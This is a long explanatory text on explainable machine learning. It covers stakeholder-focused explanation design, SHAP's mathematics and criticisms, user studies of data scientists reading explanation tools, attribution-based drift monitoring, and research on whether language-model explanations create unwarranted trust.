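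A team can overlook a stakeholder, as happened with a system at Portugal's national employment agency. The system rates each unemployed person's risk of being out of work for 12 months or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors use the rating to assign people to help such as retraining or job-search training. The counsellors received SHAP scores showing which factors raised or lowered a person's risk, and policy officials received an audit of the whole system for bias. But the developers did not consider what the unemployed people needed. Someone with a low-risk rating might have wanted to challenge it to get more support.

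The explanations also unexpectedly made the counsellors more confident in their decisions and the decisions somewhat worse. Stakeholder-first design would have drawn attention to the missing group, but none of its four steps tests whether an explanation works. The loan table below adds such a test.

| Stakeholder | Goal | Question | Information | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Correct faults in the model | Does the formula underrate people who are new in a job? | Repayment records compared with scores, by years in the job | Finds a fault that a colleague planted in a test copy |
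| Engineer | Keep the live system working | Did the right figures reach the formula? | A log of inputs, units and formula versions | Traces a planted data error to its source |
| Loan officer | Decide when to overrule | How reliable is this score? | Error rates for similar borrowers | Overrules more wrong scores without overruling more right ones |
| Applicant who wants to reapply | Get a loan later | What would have to change? | Changes that would be enough, such as four years in the job | Can name a change that is both sufficient and possible for them |
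| Applicant who disputes the refusal | Have the decision reviewed | Are the figures about me right? | The figures used, and whom to contact | Spots an error in a sample letter and knows how to report it |
| Regulator | Check that the lender treats people lawfully | Are the stated reasons true? | Stored inputs, scores and reasons | Can reproduce a sample of old refusals |

The applicant has two rows because, as Suresh and colleagues argued, people in the same role can have different objectives. The loan officer's test is the hardest to run because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The test might have to rely on old loans that officers approved despite a low score.

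### Methods without a stated purpose

Even with a completed table, a team may struggle to find a suitable technique in the research literature. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers develop explanation methods before establishing what the methods should achieve and how to judge them. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined an objective for explanations and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

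They also want claims about explanations to be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove them wrong. "This method helps users trust the model" is too vague to refute, but an experiment could test whether loan officers who see an explanation catch more wrong scores than officers who see only the score. Their checklist for papers asks for a precise objective, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They praise counterfactual explanations for having a clear objective, which is to find the smallest feasible change that would alter the output.

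Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because it was backed by rigorous research. Some 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share struggled to explain results to end users. Yet about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. This suggests that methods without clear foundations can still be useful, although people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

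The paper responds to three objections:

- Existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should look for better ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests that would also apply to future methods.
- Quick experiments may help practitioners sooner. They accept that this speed can be valuable but warn that neglecting principles wastes effort on dead ends.
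- Agreement may emerge from trying many methods, much as deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could watch accuracy improve on shared benchmarks, whereas researchers on explanation have no comparable measure of progress.

The last reply is convincing because a benchmark is a stated objective that everyone can test against. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want to stop work on new methods, and they mostly exempt research into models' inner workings for the sake of scientific understanding.

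### Who does this work inside an organisation

Someone also needs the time and authority to do this. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that model builders, breakers and consumers negotiate explanations throughout a project. Builders are mainly data scientists and engineers. Breakers are the domain experts, product managers and auditors who check whether a model does what it should. Consumers use the model's output.

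The negotiation starts before a model exists. One builder in finance reviewed the available data with business staff and asked what they thought drove the outcome. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "model white paper" that explains each input and why using it does not risk breaking the law. Later discussions cover working versions of the model. One doctor who built models described feedback meetings about every three weeks. A data scientist in healthcare learned that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 factors, or even for the top ten if they could not act on them. The doctors named five things they always look at. It took several discussions to decide what to display.

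Experts' expectations can also be wrong. One consultant said that most of his clients' beliefs about their data were true but some were folk wisdom, which he called "superstition". When a model contradicts an expert, the builder has to work out which of them to correct.

After launch, people the team did not plan for may ask for explanations. One interviewee said that when a bank denies a loan, its sales representatives are often more curious about the reason than the customer is. Another explained that representatives want to grant more loans and look for ways to turn a refusal into an approval. The loan table would need a separate row for sales representatives.

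Builders also use explanations to win their colleagues' trust. One said his team had more freedom to choose its models once the audit and compliance staff trusted his work. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, so the study mainly reports what builders think other groups want.

For *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for Mozilla, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more. The respondents all worked on transparency, but mainly to debug their models and make them more accurate. They cited audits and legal compliance least. According to Thoughtworks, the consultancy that collaborated on the research, builders put accuracy and achieving the system's target far above legal and ethical compliance.

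Their leaders rarely made transparency a priority. One builder reported that management would enforce it only if it became mandatory, and that staff could discuss ethics as long as the discussion didn't lead to decisions that hurt the business. Of the 52 respondents, 31 could veto decisions about AI, while the other 21 could only advise.

People outside the company got the least. Only one person answered the survey's question about what builders currently provide to people affected by a decision, and said that such people generally cannot debug the system. None of the 26 respondents to another question described providing anything to watchdogs such as NGOs. Builders ranked dashboards highly as a way to inform clients, but none of their organisations offered them. They often supplied model cards, which they ranked lowest. Of the 19 who answered a question about explanation tools, none fully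 trusted the results and 63% distrusted them.

Only 19 people finished the survey, so many of its figures are based on a few answers. It also predates the EU's AI Act, which may have made legal compliance a stronger motive. However, in Moshkovitz and colleagues' more recent survey, only 8.8% of respondents named compliance as a goal of their explanations.

The first steps in a playbook from the BAIR Responsible AI Initiative at Berkeley are to make transparency a leadership priority, set a strategy, assign responsibilities and reward the work. The next step is to give builders documents about models and deployers documents about whole systems.

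## What do engineers and data scientists get from explanation tools?

Data scientists and engineers both use explanation tools for debugging, but they look for different faults. Data scientists look for problems in the data and the model, such as missing values that someone filled in badly. Engineers watch the live system for failures, drift (incoming data that no longer resembles the training data) and regressions (a new version performing worse than the one it replaced). In a small team, one person may do both jobs.

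Both groups use feature attribution tools such as SHAP. The loan formula is small enough to show SHAP's calculation in full.

### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows a method that game theorists have used since 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between one applicant's score and the average score. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each input changes the expected score when it joins. An input's Shapley value is the average of those changes:

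φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. The number of inputs in the group is |S|, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The first bracket weights each group by the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the group S comes before i.

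For the loan formula, v(S) uses the applicant's own figures for the known inputs and the average applicant's figures for the rest, assuming that the inputs are independent. When no inputs are known, the expected score is 58. The table shows the effect of adding years in the job to each possible group of known inputs.

| Inputs already known | Expected score before | Expected score after | Change | Weight |
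|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 43 | −15 | 1/3 |
| Income | 52 | 37 | −15 | 1/6 |
| Debt | 54 | 39 | −15 | 1/6 |
| Income and debt | 48 | 33 | −15 | 1/3 |

Years in the job therefore gets −15. The same steps give income −6 and debt −4, and the three values add up to −25, the gap between 33 and 58.

Every change in the table is the same because the formula is a plain sum. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that when such a formula has independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average. For income, that is 0.6 × (40 − 50) = −6. In a more complex model, the change depends on which inputs are already known, so the averaging matters. The number of groups doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so SHAP usually approximates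 the result.

Shapley's method is popular partly because it is the only way to divide the whole payoff that meets three conditions. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same value, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and if someone adds two models together, each input's Shapley values add together too.

Now suppose a data scientist merges two tables and the "years in the job" column ends up in the data twice. The retrained model gives each copy a weight of 2.5, half the original 5. Every applicant's score stays the same, but the explanation changes.

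| Input | Entered once | Entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | −15 | −7.5 |
| Years in the job (copy) | | −7.5 |
| Income | −6 | −6 |
| Debt | −4 | −4 |

On a bar chart, the main reason for the refusal now looks barely more important than income. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a sensitive input such as race has a near-perfect stand-in in the data, two auditors can reach different figures for its influence depending on whether they count the stand-in as a separate input.

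### Mathematical objections and replies

Another problem is how the calculation fills in the inputs that v(S) treats as unknown. One version ignores the known inputs when it does this. If a model uses age as well as years in the job, the explanation may then depend partly on the model's score for a 20-year-old with 25 years in the job, though the model was never trained on such people. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but gave harmless scores to these unrealistic ones, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

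Another version fills in only values that fit the known inputs. This avoids combinations that no real person could have, but it can give credit to an input the model never uses, just because that input helps predict one it does use. Some researchers consider this a paradox, while others find it useful because it can show that race influences a score through an applicant's neighbourhood.

One proposed remedy is to add knowledge about causes and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the data scientist knows that the second years column derives from the first, the copy's value becomes zero and the original's returns to −15. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much the data scientist knows.

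Shapley values also hide interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its inputs, each of which averages zero. For inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets a Shapley value of 5, so the explanation doesn't show that one input was ten times larger than the other.

Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that SHAP can reliably test any claim about a model only when the model's inputs do not interact. They suggest a practical check using a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The loan formula is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. If a GAM trained on the same data is about as accurate as the complex model, the data scientist can generally trust SHAP for the complex model. GAMs are often accurate enough on tables of data like a lender's, but Enouen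 and Liu found a large gap in accuracy on a task of recognising birds in photographs.

The check is only a rule of thumb when inputs are correlated. The loan formula with its duplicated column is still a GAM, so it would pass, even though its SHAP scores understate how much time in the job matters.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that SHAP's definition of importance is wrong. One of their examples has two inputs, A and B, which are each 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 1.5 when B is 1 and −0.5 when B is 0. Suppose both inputs are 1 and someone asks why the output is 1:

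- The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output to 1, a change of +0.25.
- Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A afterwards lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25.
- A's two changes cancel, so its Shapley value is 0. B's changes are +0.5 and 0, so its value is 0.25.

SHAP therefore assigns no credit to the input that guarantees the output, and some credit to an input that makes no difference as long as A stays at 1. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases for models with smooth, continuous outputs.

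Their alternative keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. A then gets 1 and B gets 0. They compared the two methods' rankings of the top inputs on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but they did not test whether data scientists find more faults when they use the new scores.

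Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's popularity cannot establish its rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with it. They are replying to a defence of SHAP, which they quote, based on its record. Researchers have used SHAP in work published in leading journals, and the paper that introduced it had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

A stronger defence is that the two methods measure different things. Learning that B is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so B's score is a reasonable measure of how this input changed our expectations. It would be a mistake to read the score as showing that the output would change if B changed. A data scientist can use SHAP safely if they know what its scores measure, but experiments suggest that few do.

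### Do the tools help data scientists find faults?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often encounter. They then built six such problems into an exercise using 1994 US census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company worked through it. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP, which explained a more complex model of almost the same accuracy. Both tools came with a tutorial and charted the whole model, individual inputs and individual predictions.

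| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Data that changes over time | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicated categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate job types | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
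| Arbitrary grouping | Weekly working hours were in broad bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A question asked how to improve the model based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The paper reports that participants noticed 2.5 problems each on average. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The two problems that most people noticed were also the ones the questions hinted at most strongly. Only three people noticed the redundant inputs, the same kind of fault as the second years column in the loan data.

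Participants were nonetheless confident. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. The false ages produced a visible spike at 38, which should have prompted them to check the data. One participant noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular. A few distrusted them, including one who lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

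For a larger test, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw charts from either the GAM or SHAP. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

Of the eight outcomes the researchers had decided in advance to analyse, the rearrangement changed only one: people who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. It made no significant difference to the other seven:

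- how accurately they read the charts
- how confident they were that they understood the charts
- how confident they were that the explanations were reasonable
- how much mental effort the task took
- how ready they thought the model was for use
- whether they voiced suspicions about the data or model
- whether they voiced suspicions about the tool

So people did notice the nonsense, but they rarely objected to it. Across the groups, about two-thirds rated the model ready for use. Few could say what the charts showed. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood it.

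GAM users read the charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. The two tools explained different models and drew different charts, so it is unclear from the study which difference mattered. In an unplanned analysis, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

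Everyone in the 2020 study had a tool, so it could not show whether having one was better than having none. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners a similar census exercise and five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. One group had no ready-made explanations and had to find or write code to get them. The others had a GAM, SHAP, or an interactive dashboard from either Microsoft or Google.

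The group without a tool answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% to 44% in the four groups with tools. Random guessing would have scored 40%, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. But the people with tools were not choosing at random, since their wrong answers were often the ones that the charts made look obvious.

They also spent three to five minutes on the questions, compared with almost 20 minutes for the group without a tool. Kaur and colleagues conclude that a ready-made chart encourages people to settle for the first answer that looks good enough. They had expected the interactive dashboards to make people think harder, but the dashboards took more effort than the plain charts without improving accuracy. Participants all received the same $25 gift card, so they had little to lose by hurrying. A data scientist who is responsible for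 a model at work may be more careful.

More recent evidence on whether these tools help people find faults is also discouraging. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 people to check a model of Californian house prices using SHAP and LIME. He had corrupted the income figures for a quarter of the expensive homes and swapped the labels on longitude and number of households. Participants liked the tools and felt they understood the model, but two found one of the faults with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. Fourteen of the 21 were computer science students, so experienced developers might do better.

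In an earlier survey of 17 people, half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit in using SHAP and LIME to find faults, while none of the less experienced ones expected any. Weber suggests that experts may use the tools to confirm suspicions they already have. That can be useful, but it would not help them find faults they had not thought of.

### How experts and novices use SHAP

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They classed them as experts or novices using an AI literacy test and an interview about their experience. Participants explored the data and charts while thinking aloud, wrote their own code if they wished, and then answered ten questions.

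Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions tested how well people interpreted the model's outputs and explanations, not whether they could find a corrupted column, so the scores do not show that novices are better at debugging. Both groups rated their confidence in their answers at about 6 out of 7.

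The difference in how the groups worked is more informative. Experts first considered the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses, then used SHAP as one of several checks. They skimmed charts that resembled ones they had seen and often wrote code to test an idea directly. Novices moved quickly to the charts, studied each one closely, and based their explanation of the data on them. They spent 12.1% of the session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts.

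Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth. Experts sometimes stopped investigating once they had a theory, and several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two experts recognised that SHAP was helping to expose those problems.

Novices also preferred simple bar charts, which some experts considered too simplistic. Experts preferred dense charts and tables that let them compare cases, and asked for details of how SHAP had calculated the numbers. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that tools could prompt novices to check a chart against the raw data and give experts access to the calculation. They also propose that colleagues write down their interpretations separately before discussing them, so that an expert's doubts do not silence a novice who has noticed something odd. The study did not test these ideas. Its participants were all between 21 and 30, so even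 the experts were early in their careers.

### What engineers watch in a running system

Engineers often can't measure directly whether a running system is still accurate. A lender, for example, may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. In the meantime, engineers can monitor the inputs and the predictions, and they can use attribution tools to monitor how much each input contributes to those predictions.

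*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a case at Google, where both worked. In October 2019, an engineer received an automatic alert that one input to a large recommendation model had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply. Another team produced that input, and a change to its infrastructure had left the value missing for many cases. The engineer retrained the model, which came to rely on two other inputs instead, and accuracy recovered. Google used this story to promote its monitoring service, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, though the fault was real and the alert led to a repair.

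The method compares the average size of each input's attribution in the live system with its average size in training. Suppose the lender's employment records stop arriving and the software fills in 4 years, the average, for everyone. The applicant who scored 33 would now score 48 and get the loan. A check on the input's average value would show no change, but the input's attribution would be 5 × (4 − 4) = 0 for every applicant, which would set off an alert. A check on the distribution of the input's values would also catch this fault, because every applicant would have the same value. But the attribution is in points of the score, so it also indicates how much the fault matters.

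Taly and Sato acknowledge that attribution alerts can miss serious problems. A model's attributions cannot reveal a change in something the model ignores. For example, suppose a lender trained its model only on salaried employees, who were more likely to repay if they had been in one job for a long time. The lender then began lending to freelancers, for whom time in one job did not predict repayment. If the model does not use employment type, the attribution for employment type stays at zero, even though the model now misjudges many applicants.

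Attribution alerts can also be false alarms. If a new version of the loan model contains the duplicated years column, the attribution for years in the job halves even though no applicant's score has changed. Taly and Sato suggest avoiding this by adding up the attributions of related inputs. Here that restores the full −15, but engineers first have to notice that the columns are related. Taly and Sato also recommend using attribution alerts together with checks on the inputs themselves.

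Amazon sells a similar service. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, data scientists and engineers can set an alert for when attributions drift past a threshold. AWS still maintains the monitoring service but does not plan to add features.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed and Barnett, 2025), a review of 136 papers, reports that changes that degrade a running model are common. Yet an earlier study summarised in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that most models in use had no monitoring. The same paper describes interviews with 18 machine learning engineers, who struggled to investigate alerts, trace a bug through a chain of connected models and debug rare errors. An attribution score might help an engineer investigate an alert by showing which input to examine, but the engineer still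 has to find out what happened to that input.

Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists repeated and false alerts among the unsolved problems, along with telling real drift from seasonal patterns and noise. It also lists drift in the outputs of language models, which need different inspection tools than credit scores do.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to machine learning systems being both software and models of the world. If applicants' average time in the job falls from 4 years to 2, the data feed may have broken, or a wave of layoffs may have left many people in new jobs. Either could trigger the same alert. An engineer should repair a broken feed, but after layoffs a data scientist may need to check whether the model still works for the new applicants.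 To find out which happened, they will probably have to ask the people who supply the data.

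## Why do explanations made for engineers fail end users?

An engineer who sees a strange attribution score can open the data, rerun the model or ask a colleague, but a loan applicant who sees the same score can do none of these. An explanation that helps someone repair a model may therefore be of little use to anyone else.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they hoped to get from them. The other 30 or so discussed how their organisations used explanations. Most of these explanations went to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check and debug models. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers and three served specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. None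 served end users, a term Bhatt and colleagues usually use for the people affected by a model's decisions.

Most of the organisations that discussed their use of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI. They probably took more interest in explanation than the average company, so the gap may have been wider elsewhere.

### A percentage for the customer

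One company in the study explained credit models on behalf of lenders. It hoped customers would eventually see its explanations too, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", with a note on whether age correlated positively with the predicted outcome.

The company calculated these percentages from Shapley values, ignoring their signs. For the applicant who scored 33, time in the job accounted for 15 of the 25 points separating them from the average applicant, so the message would attribute 60% of the outcome to time in the job. It would leave out the comparison with the average and the fact that the applicant was only 12 points short of a loan.

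The percentages can be even more confusing for someone who is approved. Suppose another applicant with an income of 70, average debt and one year in the job scores 55 and gets the loan. Her income added 12 points compared with the average and her short time in the job took away 15, so the message would attribute 56% of her approval to something that counted against her. The note about correlation might not help, because a positive correlation is good news if the model predicts repayment and bad news if it predicts default.

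A risk analyst could still use these figures. At the lenders, analysts reviewed the Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the same factors a human would. If age accounted for 55% of many decisions, they would know to investigate.

### Why explanations stayed with engineers

Models often pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Another company in the study analysed videos of drivers' faces and found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. This finding told the engineers what to fix, but would only have puzzled a driver. In lending, explanations based on correlations can also mislead. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An applicant who learns that a short time in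 the job cost them 15 points may conclude that changing jobs made them a worse borrower, when the model has only found a pattern in past loans.

Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgment as the standard for a correct explanation. The company that served lenders preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's results did not match human intuition. When an expert disagrees with an explanation, the explanation, the model or the expert could be wrong. Customers, unlike engineers, cannot investigate which it is, so some organisations had experts check explanations before any user saw them. This protects customers from nonsense, but it may also filter out true explanations of a model that behaves strangely.

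An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced premiums for similar people. It used influence functions, a technique that estimates which training examples most affected a prediction, but the calculation was too slow to show customers the results. When the insurer let it finish, many of the most influential examples were outliers, unusual drivers who affected the predictions for everyone. A customer who asked about similar drivers would have seen people quite unlike her, though engineers could have used the same list to look for odd records in the data.

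Counterfactual explanations are easier for customers to understand, but the software may suggest changes that nobody could make. Many methods look for the smallest change that alters the outcome, so someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change. If the software treats one thousand of income, one thousand of debt and one year in the job as equally large steps, the applicant who scored 33 would pass with an income of 40.3 thousand, a debt of 19.6 thousand and 3.3 years in the job. If it counts time in months instead, the smallest change leads to an income of 46.1 thousand, a debt of 11.8 thousand and 1 year and 4 months in the job. Both answers are mathematically correct, but the first mostly requires the applicant to wait more than two years, and the second requires them to raise their income by 15% and pay off 40% of their debt within about four months.

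Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since explanations can reveal details of a model or of the people in its training data. The insurer could hardly tell a driver which past customers influenced her premium without disclosing something about them. Martens and colleagues imagine a hospital technician who repeatedly requests explanations for one patient, combines them with public information, and works out that the patient is a colleague with a high genetic risk. Data scientists who train a model usually have access to its data already, so an explanation reveals less to them.

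Many organisations had not decided why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and it sometimes became a formality. A company has to find out what its customers need from an explanation, whereas an engineer fixing a bug already has a purpose for one.

### Has the gap closed?

In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations about the software that recommends articles. No organisation clearly reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose. Three had internal dashboards that helped editors monitor the recommendations, and engineers often debugged by hand. One organisation gave readers generic explanations such as "based in the area", and several others were open to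 explaining recommendations in future.

The reasons differed from those in 2020, when Bhatt and colleagues mostly heard about technical obstacles. Several of the news staff doubted that readers wanted explanations at all. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had contacted the team in the recommender's first year. Another interviewee summed up the newsrooms' fear of complaints as "don't poke the bear". But readers who do not know that software chose their articles are unlikely to ask how it works, so a lack of enquiries is weak evidence that they would not benefit from explanations. Lenders' customers may also care more, because a wrongly refused loan matters much more than a poor recommendation.

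Even when developers try to write for end users, they often write for people like themselves. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) studied 194 graduate students, most with experience in data science or software engineering. The students had to explain a device that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. After some training in explanation techniques, they spent about eight hours designing a handbook page about the whole system and a handout about a single diagnosis.

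In the first of two experiments, 98% of the explanations of a single diagnosis marked the parts of the image that had influenced the model, but almost half included no description of what the marked areas meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The researchers judged that people without machine learning expertise would not understand 88% of the solutions. Only four of the explanations for patients met the required eighth-grade reading level.

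The students had to follow a policy that asked for clear, accessible explanations. In the first experiment, they assessed their own compliance and often reported that they had complied when they clearly had not. In the second, their grades depended on complying. Compliance improved, and more students put the model in the context of a patient's care, but the explanations were still full of jargon. One student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

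A few students did much better. One handout began, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." It described what was happening in the eye and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. Even the good handouts contained more than the clinicians the researchers consulted wanted, as they preferred to give the result, the next step and a contact for questions or concerns.

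The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients. The students had no access to patients or clinicians, though a company's developers might. The study therefore shows what developers produce with little help, which is probably a common situation.

### Three robots that explained themselves

Developers also read explanations differently from other people. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), presented at the CHI conference in 2024, compared 96 university students taking an AI course with 83 people who had no training in AI or programming. The second group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

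Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that succeeded and failed in exactly the same way. Only their explanations differed:

- One gave a reason in natural language, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One stated its action, such as "I will stand still", without a reason.
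- One displayed five numbers with no labels.

The numbers were Q-values, the software's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. All three robots chose the action with the highest value. Participants did not know what the numbers meant, and labels would not have shown why one action scored higher than another.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. The table shows the order wherever the difference was statistically significant.

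| Quality | People with AI training | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first, no clear difference between statements and numbers | Numbers last, no clear difference between reasons and statements |
| Friendliness | Reasons, statements, numbers | Reasons, statements, numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, statements | No clear difference |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons first, no clear difference between statements and numbers | Numbers last, no clear difference between reasons and statements |
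| Understandability | Reasons, statements, numbers | Numbers last, no clear difference between reasons and statements |

Overall, the robot that gave reasons did best, followed by the one that made statements and then the one that displayed numbers. But both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the statements, yet rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent. They associated mathematics with logic, and many expected to use the numbers for debugging. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action.

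People without AI training were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One said, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." They also valued the plain statements in a way the researchers had not intended. When a robot announced a move and then made it, the robot seemed to be working properly, although the announcement explained nothing.

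Ehsan and colleagues call such effects explainability pitfalls: an explanation causes harm even though nobody designed it to deceive. A lender that shows applicants a table of SHAP scores could impress some of them in the same way without telling them anything they can use.

The study measured impressions of robots that behaved identically, so it couldn't show whether people would trust a worse robot because of its numbers. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than AI training, such as their familiarity with technology. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a partly similar result from a task with right and wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, text explanations misled people without AI experience most often (73.3% of the time), while bar charts most often misled people with experience (59.0%).

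### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The robots also illustrate a conflict between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to a person. The numbers were faithful because the software used them to choose each action. The reasons came from a separate program that generated what a human might say while making the same moves. Participants preferred the reasons, even though they were less closely connected to the robot's calculations.

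*CAuSE* (2025) gives a similar example from a model that works with text and images. The explanation "the answer is in the sky above the clouds" resembles what a person wrote but leaves out what the model predicted. "Yes because it is black and white" includes the prediction but sounds odd. A developer needs the second explanation because it may reveal a fault, but an end user may well prefer the first and never learn of any fault.

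Faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods that made explanations more faithful while human judges still found them plausible. But faithfulness doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each graph the AI had used, and it was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

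People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, so those with flawed explanations had little sense of how well they understood the AI. Engineers often use correctness scores to choose between explanation methods, but a small improvement in the score may make no difference to users.

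Language models can easily produce plausible explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people thought they understood an AI's decisions better, and said they trusted the AI more, when a language model wrote explanations for them. These results are about perceptions, so they don't show whether people actually understood the decisions better or had good reason to trust the AI more.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such trust was justified. They gave high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations. The last column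 below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning trace (the text it wrote while working towards the answer) | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

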